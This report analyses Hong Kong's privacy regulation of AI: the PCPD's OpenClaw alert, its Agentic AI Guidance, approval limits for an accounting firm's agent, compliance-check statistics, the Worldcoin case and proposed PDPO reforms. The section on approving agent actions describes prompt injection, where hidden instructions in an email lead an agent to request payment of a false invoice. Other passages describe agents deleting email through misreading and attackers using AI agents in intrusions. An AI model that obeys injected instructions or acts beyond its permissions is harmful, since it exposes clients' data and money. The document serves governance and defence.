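An AI agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it carries out tasks as well as answers questions. OpenClaw is an agent that users download, connect to an AI model of their choice and instruct through a messaging app. On 16 March 2026, the PCPD (2026) issued an alert about OpenClaw and similar agents. At about the same time, the government told its departments not to install OpenClaw on computers linked to the government network, as The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026) reported.

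The PCPD was concerned that agents often have default access to files, email, account credentials and browser contents. An agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete all of a user's email. Hackers could exploit flaws in the agent, or hide malicious code in the plugins and "skills" that users install to extend it. The PCPD advised granting an agent only the access it needs, using the latest official version, separating the agent from other systems, vetting its plugins and continually reassessing the risk. It also suggested that people keep the final say over actions such as sending data or changing system settings.

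A week later, in *Strong privacy safeguards are vital for safe AI use*, Chung (2026) added that a data breach caused by an agent may contravene the PDPO's security principle. The PCPD's Agentic AI Guidance (2026) then stated that agents are not legal persons, so the organisation that deploys one remains accountable as the data user. The firm would therefore be responsible if its agent sent a tax return to the wrong client.

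Reed Smith's *Hong Kong’s new Guidance on protecting personal data privacy* (2026) somewhat overstates the change when it says the Agentic AI Guidance, published on 25 August, signals a "step-change" in the regulator's expectations. The March alert had already covered the risks of extensive access, system flaws and unsafe plugins, along with most of the security advice, and the law has not changed.

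The PCPD added two risks in August. One is *function creep*, in which an agent combines data from several sources, or its supplier trains a model on the data, for a purpose beyond the original one. The other arises when several agents work together. One agent might misread a client's income, and the next might use the wrong figure in a tax calculation. Using several agents also makes it harder to trace where the error began and to answer the client's request for correction.

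The nine recommendations are voluntary, but most of them rest on a binding DPP:

| Recommendation | DPP cited | Also for individuals? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not collect data excessively or just in case it proves useful, and limit what the agent can reach | DPP 1 | Yes |
| 2. Disclose the use of agents in collection notices and privacy policies | DPP 1 and DPP 5 | No |
| 3. Keep the data accurate, for example through human review | DPP 2 | Yes |
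| 4. Set maximum retention periods for chat histories, caches and long-term memory | DPP 2 | Yes |
| 5. Define the agent's purposes, and obtain consent for new ones | DPP 3 | Yes |
| 6. Secure the system with minimum access, vetted plugins, guardrails and logs | DPP 4 | Yes |
| 7. Choose systems that support requests for access and correction | DPP 6 | No |
| 8. Test before use, keep assessing the risk, and have a human in the loop for decisions that may affect people significantly | None | No |
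| 9. Assign responsibilities, bind vendors by contract and train staff | DPP 2 and DPP 4, for vendors | No |

An organisation that ignores the advice on access and then suffers a leak may find it hard to show that it took all practicable steps to secure the data, as DPP 4 requires. For individuals, the five recommendations are often only advice, because the PDPO exempts from the DPPs any data that people hold only for household or recreational purposes.

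To improve accuracy, the PCPD suggests *chain of thought*, which prompts a model to work through a problem in intermediate steps, and *retrieval-augmented generation*, which supplies it with relevant documents. Chain of thought can reduce errors in reasoning but will not reveal that a client's address is out of date, whereas retrieval can if the firm's records are current.

### The firm gives an agent access to email and payments

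Suppose the accounting firm now wants an agent to ask clients for missing documents and prepare payments to suppliers. The firm's ban on entering client data cannot apply to this agent, because the inbox it would use is full of client data. The firm needs a separate policy that controls what the agent can access and do.

The Agentic AI Guidance includes a security checklist of 31 items, which the PCPD based partly on a mainland Chinese standard of July 2026. It follows an agent through five stages:

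1. Evaluation. The firm writes down the agent's two purposes, looks for built-in safeguards and checks recent developments in the product. It rejects an agent with significant and unreasonable security risks.
2. Preparation. It obtains the installation files from the official source and verifies them, chooses the language model and the place where the agent will run, updates its privacy notices and trains staff.
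3. Deployment. It turns on logging, withholds administrator rights, restricts the agent's access and defines high-risk operations. It avoids automated installation scripts from unverified sources.
4. Use. It backs up important data, checks the agent's long-term memory by hand, removes unused skills and follows up security alerts.
5. Uninstalling. It stops the agent, exports any data it needs to keep and cleans up the system. It should also cancel the agent's access to the mailbox and the bank.

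For the deployment stage, the firm could set these limits:

| Area | What the agent may do alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Read one shared mailbox, draft replies, and send standard reminders without attachments to addresses on file | Sending an attachment, or writing to a new address |
| Client files | See a list of missing documents, but not the tax files themselves | Any wider access |
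| Payments | Prepare a payment from an approved invoice | A partner releases every payment in the bank's own system |
| Deletion | Move email to a holding folder | Permanent deletion |
| Settings | Nothing | Any change, including a new plugin |

The PCPD's examples of actions that need human approval are sending personal data to third parties, permanently deleting it and changing system configurations. It does not list payments, although it mentions that agents settle them. The firm should require approval for payments too, because a payment to a fraudster is high-stakes and hard to reverse.

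The PCPD sets no retention periods, so the firm has to choose its own. It might erase the agent's conversations and memory after 30 days and its action logs after 12 months. The PCPD suggests logging what the agent did, when and why it did it, and which tools and data it used. The firm can log a document's reference number instead of its contents, so that the log does not duplicate client files. Invoices and tax records belong in the firm's own filing system, where the usual retention rules apply.

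### Approving an agent's actions

Human approval becomes impractical if an agent needs it for every step. An agent that handles 60 emails a day and takes ten steps on each would need 600 approvals a day. At 20 seconds each, the reviewer would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes on them, and would probably soon start approving steps without reading them.

The PCPD advises organisations to match supervision to risk. They should consider the agent's purpose, how sensitive the data is, whether the action is reversible and how it could affect people. They should keep human approval for "high-stakes, irreversible or atypical actions" and define high-risk operations in advance so that the agent's security controls can stop them. For example, if a firm's limits leave 15 approvals a day, a manager who spends two minutes on each can finish in half an hour.

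This is sensible, but the PCPD leaves the hardest parts to the organisation. Software can only stop an atypical action if someone has defined what is atypical, such as a new bank account number or more than 20 recipients. A series of harmless steps can also end in a harmful one. For example, an agent might confuse two clients called Chan and attach one client's bank statement to an email to the other. A manager who sees only "Send email to Mr Chan?" will probably approve it. The approval screen needs to show the full address, the attachment and the client file it came from.

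Approval is also a weak defence against fraud. A fraudster can hide instructions to the agent in an ordinary email, which is known as prompt injection. The PCPD does not list this among its five risks. The agent might then produce a convincing request to pay a false invoice. Before releasing the money, the partner should check the account number against the firm's supplier records rather than rely on the agent's explanation. Limits on access are more dependable because they still work when the partner is tired. For example, an agent without access to the tax files cannot send them to anyone.

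## How the office checks and enforces, and what it has found

The PCPD has completed three rounds of *compliance checks* on AI, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, reviewing how selected organisations handled personal data. It made recommendations at the end of each round and found no breach of the PDPO.

### Three rounds of checks

The first round of compliance checks ran from August 2023 to February 2024 and covered 28 organisations, including banks, shops, beauty companies and government departments. According to the PCPD's *Implications of the Development or Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 21 of them used AI, for example to answer customers or assess job interviews. The PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2025) covers a larger second round, which added medical services, public utilities and social services. The PCPD's *The Privacy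 Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026) gives the results of a third round, which began in January 2026.

In the last two rounds, the PCPD checked whether organisations followed the Model Framework as well as the law, and in 2026 it added the Employee Checklist. A dash in the table means the PCPD published no comparable figure.

| Result | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
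|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 21 of 28 | 48 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Handled personal data through AI | 10 of 21 | 24 of 48 | 24 of 57 |
| Had an AI governance structure | 19 of 21 | 19 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Assessed privacy impact before using AI | 8 of 10 | 20 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Kept personal data collected through AI | 9 of 10 | 19 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Tested AI systems before use | – | 23 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
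| Had AI policies | – | 15 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Discussed AI at board level | – | 19 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Audited AI regularly | – | 11 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Covered AI in a data breach plan | – | 7 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Ran red-team drills (simulated attacks) | – | 7 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Consulted the PCPD's AI guidance | – | 15 of 24 | 15 of 24 |

In 2024, the PCPD measured the share of organisations with governance structures among all AI users, but in the later rounds it included only organisations that handled personal data through AI. The apparent fall from 90 to 79 per cent is therefore weak evidence of a real decline. The second row is also hard to compare across years, because the 10 organisations in 2024 collected personal data through AI, whereas the later figures include those that only used it. In 2026, 11 organisations collected and used personal data through AI, and 13 only used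 it.

That split may help to explain why the number of organisations that kept the data fell more steeply than any other figure in the table, because the 13 that collected nothing through AI had no such data to keep. The PCPD gave no split for 2025, so the fall does not show that organisations have become quicker to delete data. Chung said in 2026 that all the organisations handling personal data had specified retention periods, but the detailed results report such periods only for the seven that kept data.

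All 24 organisations had some form of human oversight in 2026, with 19 using a human in the loop and five a human in command. The PCPD did not publish the systems' risk levels, so the results don't show whether the five should have kept a person in control of each decision. Every organisation that had consulted the Model Framework used a human in the loop, compared with 10 of 12 in 2025. The framework may have persuaded them, or careful organisations may be more likely to read it. At least four organisations that had not consulted it also used a human in the loop.

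All 24 let their staff use generative AI, and 17 had written rules for it. Another five planned to.

Some security measures were less common in 2026 than in 2025. Charts in the PCPD's 2025 report and its full 2026 report show that the number of organisations using penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, fell from 20 to 11, and the number using encryption fell from 19 to 17. The PCPD nevertheless wrote that its security results were the same in both years, because all 24 organisations again had measures it considered appropriate.

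The mix of organisations changed too. The number of beauty companies fell from eight to two and the number of retailers from nine to five, while 13 of the 60 organisations in 2026 came from sectors new to the checks, such as accounting and logistics. The number of organisations with at least 100 employees fell from 43 to 38, and a small company may have no board to discuss AI. The rise in AI use from 80 to 95 per cent may be real, but the change in the sample could account for part of it.

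### What "no contravention" can show

The PCPD does not explain in any of the three releases how it chose the organisations, or whether it checked their answers by inspecting systems and records. Organisations could have supplied most of the published results by filling in a form. "No contravention" therefore means only that the PCPD found no breach in what it reviewed, which does not establish that the organisations complied.

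The sample of 24 organisations is also small. If one in ten organisations handling personal data through AI broke the law, the chance that 24 chosen at random would include no offender is 0.9^24, or about 8 per cent. If one in 20 did, the chance is about 29 per cent. Both figures assume that the PCPD would notice every breach.

Some organisations may not know that they handle personal data through AI. In 2026, the PCPD reported in detail on 24 of the 57 organisations that used AI. If an employee at one of the other 33 had pasted a customer's complaint into an unauthorised chatbot, the employer could have said in good faith, but wrongly, that it did not handle personal data through AI.

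The PCPD can also find no contravention at an organisation that has not followed the guidance. Half of the 24 had no AI policy in 2026, and five had not assessed the privacy impact of their systems beforehand, but neither omission is a breach in itself. Only seven mentioned AI in the statements they gave people when collecting data. The PCPD still found no contravention at the other 17, which supports the view that a general description of the purpose can satisfy DPP 1, but relying on this would be rash because the PCPD did not publish the statements or its reasoning.

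In a 2024 survey by the PCPD and the Hong Kong Productivity Council, a public body that advises businesses, only 28 per cent of the businesses asked about AI security policies had one. This figure is not comparable with the 12 of 24 with AI policies in 2026, because it covers only security policies and comes from a different set of businesses.

### From investigation to penalty

If the PCPD suspects a breach, it can use stronger powers than a compliance check. The usual sequence under the PDPO is as follows:

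1. *Investigation.* The PCPD investigates after a complaint or on its own initiative. It can summon witnesses, demand documents and enter premises, if necessary with a court warrant.
2. *Findings.* The Commissioner decides whether the data user has contravened the PDPO. She can publish the findings under section 48(2) if this is in the public interest.
3. *Enforcement notice.* Under section 50, she can order the data user to remedy the breach and prevent it from happening again. The data user has 14 days to appeal to the Administrative Appeals Board.
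4. *Prosecution.* Ignoring the notice is an offence under section 50A. On a first conviction, a court can impose a fine of up to HK$50,000 (about US$6,400) and two years in prison, plus HK$1,000 for each day the offence continues. The maximum fine doubles for later convictions.

The Commissioner can also choose a milder response. In August 2026, the PCPD announced that she had sent warning letters to three domestic helpers who had given their employers' names, addresses and telephone numbers to lenders without consent.

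The PCPD cannot impose fines, and breaking a DPP is not in itself an offence. A company that trains a model on customer records without the necessary consent can therefore avoid a fine by stopping when it receives a notice. Customers who suffer damage can sue for compensation under section 66, but each would have to go through a lawsuit and prove the damage.

### Worldcoin

The clearest AI-related case is the PCPD's investigation of Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises and gave them cryptocurrency. The scan produced a code for a digital identity and was meant to prove that each participant was human. According to the PCPD's *The Operation of the Worldcoin Project in Hong Kong* (2024), the project scanned the faces and irises of 8,302 people in the city.

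The PCPD did not rely on Worldcoin's own account. Its staff made ten covert visits to six sites in December 2023 and January 2024, then entered all six with court warrants on 31 January. After two rounds of inquiries, the Commissioner found breaches of four DPPs:

- Collection (DPP 1): the images were unnecessary and excessive. The operators did not explain the consent form or check participants' ages, and the form and privacy notice were not available in Chinese.
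- Retention (DPP 2): Worldcoin could keep images for up to ten years merely to train the AI models that verified users.
- Openness (DPP 5): people who did not read English could not understand its policies.
- Access and correction (DPP 6): participants had no way to report a suspected error, such as the system wrongly concluding that they had already registered.

The PCPD considered the scans unnecessary because an operator could see that the person in front of the device was human. This reasoning has a weak point, because an operator cannot see whether that person has already registered under another name, which the system evidently tried to detect. The PCPD also found that wanting training data did not justify keeping highly sensitive biometric data for ten years, though it did not say what period would have been acceptable. The retention finding does not depend on the argument about collection,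 and it matters more for other AI developers.

The Commissioner served an enforcement notice on the Worldcoin Foundation, ordering it to stop scanning faces and irises in Hong Kong. The foundation said it was "disappointed" and that it operated lawfully, according to The Standard's *Crypto barred for unfair facial iris data collection*. The case shows that the Commissioner can stop an AI-related practice under existing law. It also shows the limits of the penalties, since the published findings mention no fine and no order to delete the images or any model trained on them.

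### AI-generated intimate images

The law is harder to apply when a private individual misuses AI. In July 2025, the PCPD opened a criminal investigation after women accused a University of Hong Kong student of using AI to make indecent images of them.

The PDPO does contain an offence that needs no enforcement notice. Since October 2021, the PCPD has been able to investigate and prosecute *doxxing*, which means disclosing someone's personal data without consent, either intending to harm them or their family or being reckless about whether harm results. Someone who makes an image and keeps it has not obviously disclosed anything. The DPPs may also not apply to the image, because data held only for household or recreational purposes is exempt. At the time, Hong Kong's separate offences on intimate images covered publishing or threatening to publish them, but not making them. The PCPD's guidance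 for organisations cannot fill this gap.

### The case for guidance and the case for binding rules

The government prefers guidance, and Daniel Cheung, the acting Commissioner for Digital Policy, represents that view. In *Pragmatic Approach in AI Governance* (Cheung, 2026), he said the aim is to encourage innovative uses of AI while reducing the risks, and that AI development should be "steered by safety and driven by application".

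Guidance is quicker to write than legislation. The PCPD issued its Agentic AI Guidance about five months after its first alert on OpenClaw, whereas the proposal to regulate data processors directly dates from January 2020 and is still not law. The Worldcoin case also supports the argument that technology-neutral principles already apply to AI. The high rate of AI use among the organisations checked is weaker evidence for guidance, because it does not show that they would have used less AI under binding rules.

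The main argument for binding rules is deterrence. Yau (2026), in *Fine firms for data breaches, Hong Kong cybersecurity experts urge*, reported calls in July for fines on companies that suffer breaches. Chung now also wants the power to impose administrative fines. Her request for stronger enforcement of the underlying privacy law is compatible with her defence of voluntary guidance on AI.

Fines would not create new rights, though, so a rejected job applicant still could not demand an explanation of an AI system's decision or a human review of it. Only a change in the law could make those parts of the Model Framework binding.

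Chung also presents AI security as a matter of national security. The PCPD has tied its checks to national policy, including the "AI Plus" programme and, in 2026, the 15th Five-Year Plan. This gives organisations a political reason to take security seriously, but it may draw attention away from fairness. The published results of the checks cover encryption, drills and committees, but not how often an AI system treated someone wrongly.

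The approach also includes practical support. A 2026 AI sandbox gives 15 schools a controlled setting for trying out AI, and the PCPD launched a data privacy academy in June. Hung (2026) reported in *Hong Kong watchdog launches data privacy academy to develop top talent* that Chung linked the academy to new challenges from AI.

### The review of AI law

The Department of Justice is examining whether existing laws suit AI. On 6 March 2026, Secretary for Justice Paul Lam chaired the first meeting of the steering committee for an inter-departmental working group on the subject. According to *SJ convenes meeting on AI* (2026), he called for a "facilitative and properly controlled legal environment".

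The group's name includes "to Support Wider Application of AI", which suggests that removing legal obstacles is at least as important to it as adding safeguards. The Hong Kong Government explained in May that each policy bureau reviews the laws in its own area and looks for "targeted and practical solutions". In June, Lam said the bureaus would consider whether existing legislation was adequate, the public broadcaster RTHK (2026) reported. This method is more likely to produce amendments to separate laws than a single AI statute.

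On 2 December, the government told legislators about another working group, to coordinate the governance of AI risks, according to 陳 (2026), in *港府公佈多項措施提升AI競爭力及私隱保障*.

### The plan for mandatory breach reporting

A sharp rise in hacking is speeding up reform of the PDPO. By 29 November 2026, the PCPD had received 339 data breach notifications that year, up from 225 in the same period of 2025. Hacking accounted for 165 of them, up from 76, according to the government news report *為中小企提供免費AI保安掃描* (2026). Reporting is voluntary, so the true number of breaches may be much higher.

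Sun Dong, the Secretary for Innovation, Technology and Industry, blamed AI for part of the increase. He said hackers using AI agents could now break into a network in less than half an hour, instead of weeks or months, according to 李. The government has responded with 18 measures, including free AI security scans for about 3,000 organisations.

The proposed amendments to the PDPO, outlined in *18項強化網絡安全措施陸續推出* (2026), would make four main changes:

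| Subject | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Data breaches | Organisations report voluntarily | Data users and processors must notify the PCPD and affected people within a set time |
| Retention | Data users must not keep data longer than necessary | They must also have a policy setting retention periods |
| Data processors | The PDPO regulates them through the data user | The PCPD could investigate them and serve notices on them directly |
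| Fines | Only a court can impose them | The PCPD could impose administrative fines on data users and processors |

The government would also review the existing criminal fines. It has not announced the reporting deadline or the size of the new fines. The legislator Johnny Ng Kit-chong (吳傑莊) wants a 72-hour deadline and penalties graded by severity, while Elizabeth Quat (葛珮帆) wants the law to state clearly what data companies may collect and how they must protect it, according to 陳 (2026), *吳傑莊倡強制通報資料外洩限72小時*.

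For organisations that buy AI, the change to the rules on processors may matter most. If a supplier leaked CVs it had scored for a hotel group, the PCPD could act against both. The supplier would then have its own legal reason to agree to strict terms on security and deletion, even with a small customer. The government and the PCPD will consult the Legislative Council's Panel on Constitutional Affairs on the amendments on 21 December 2026.
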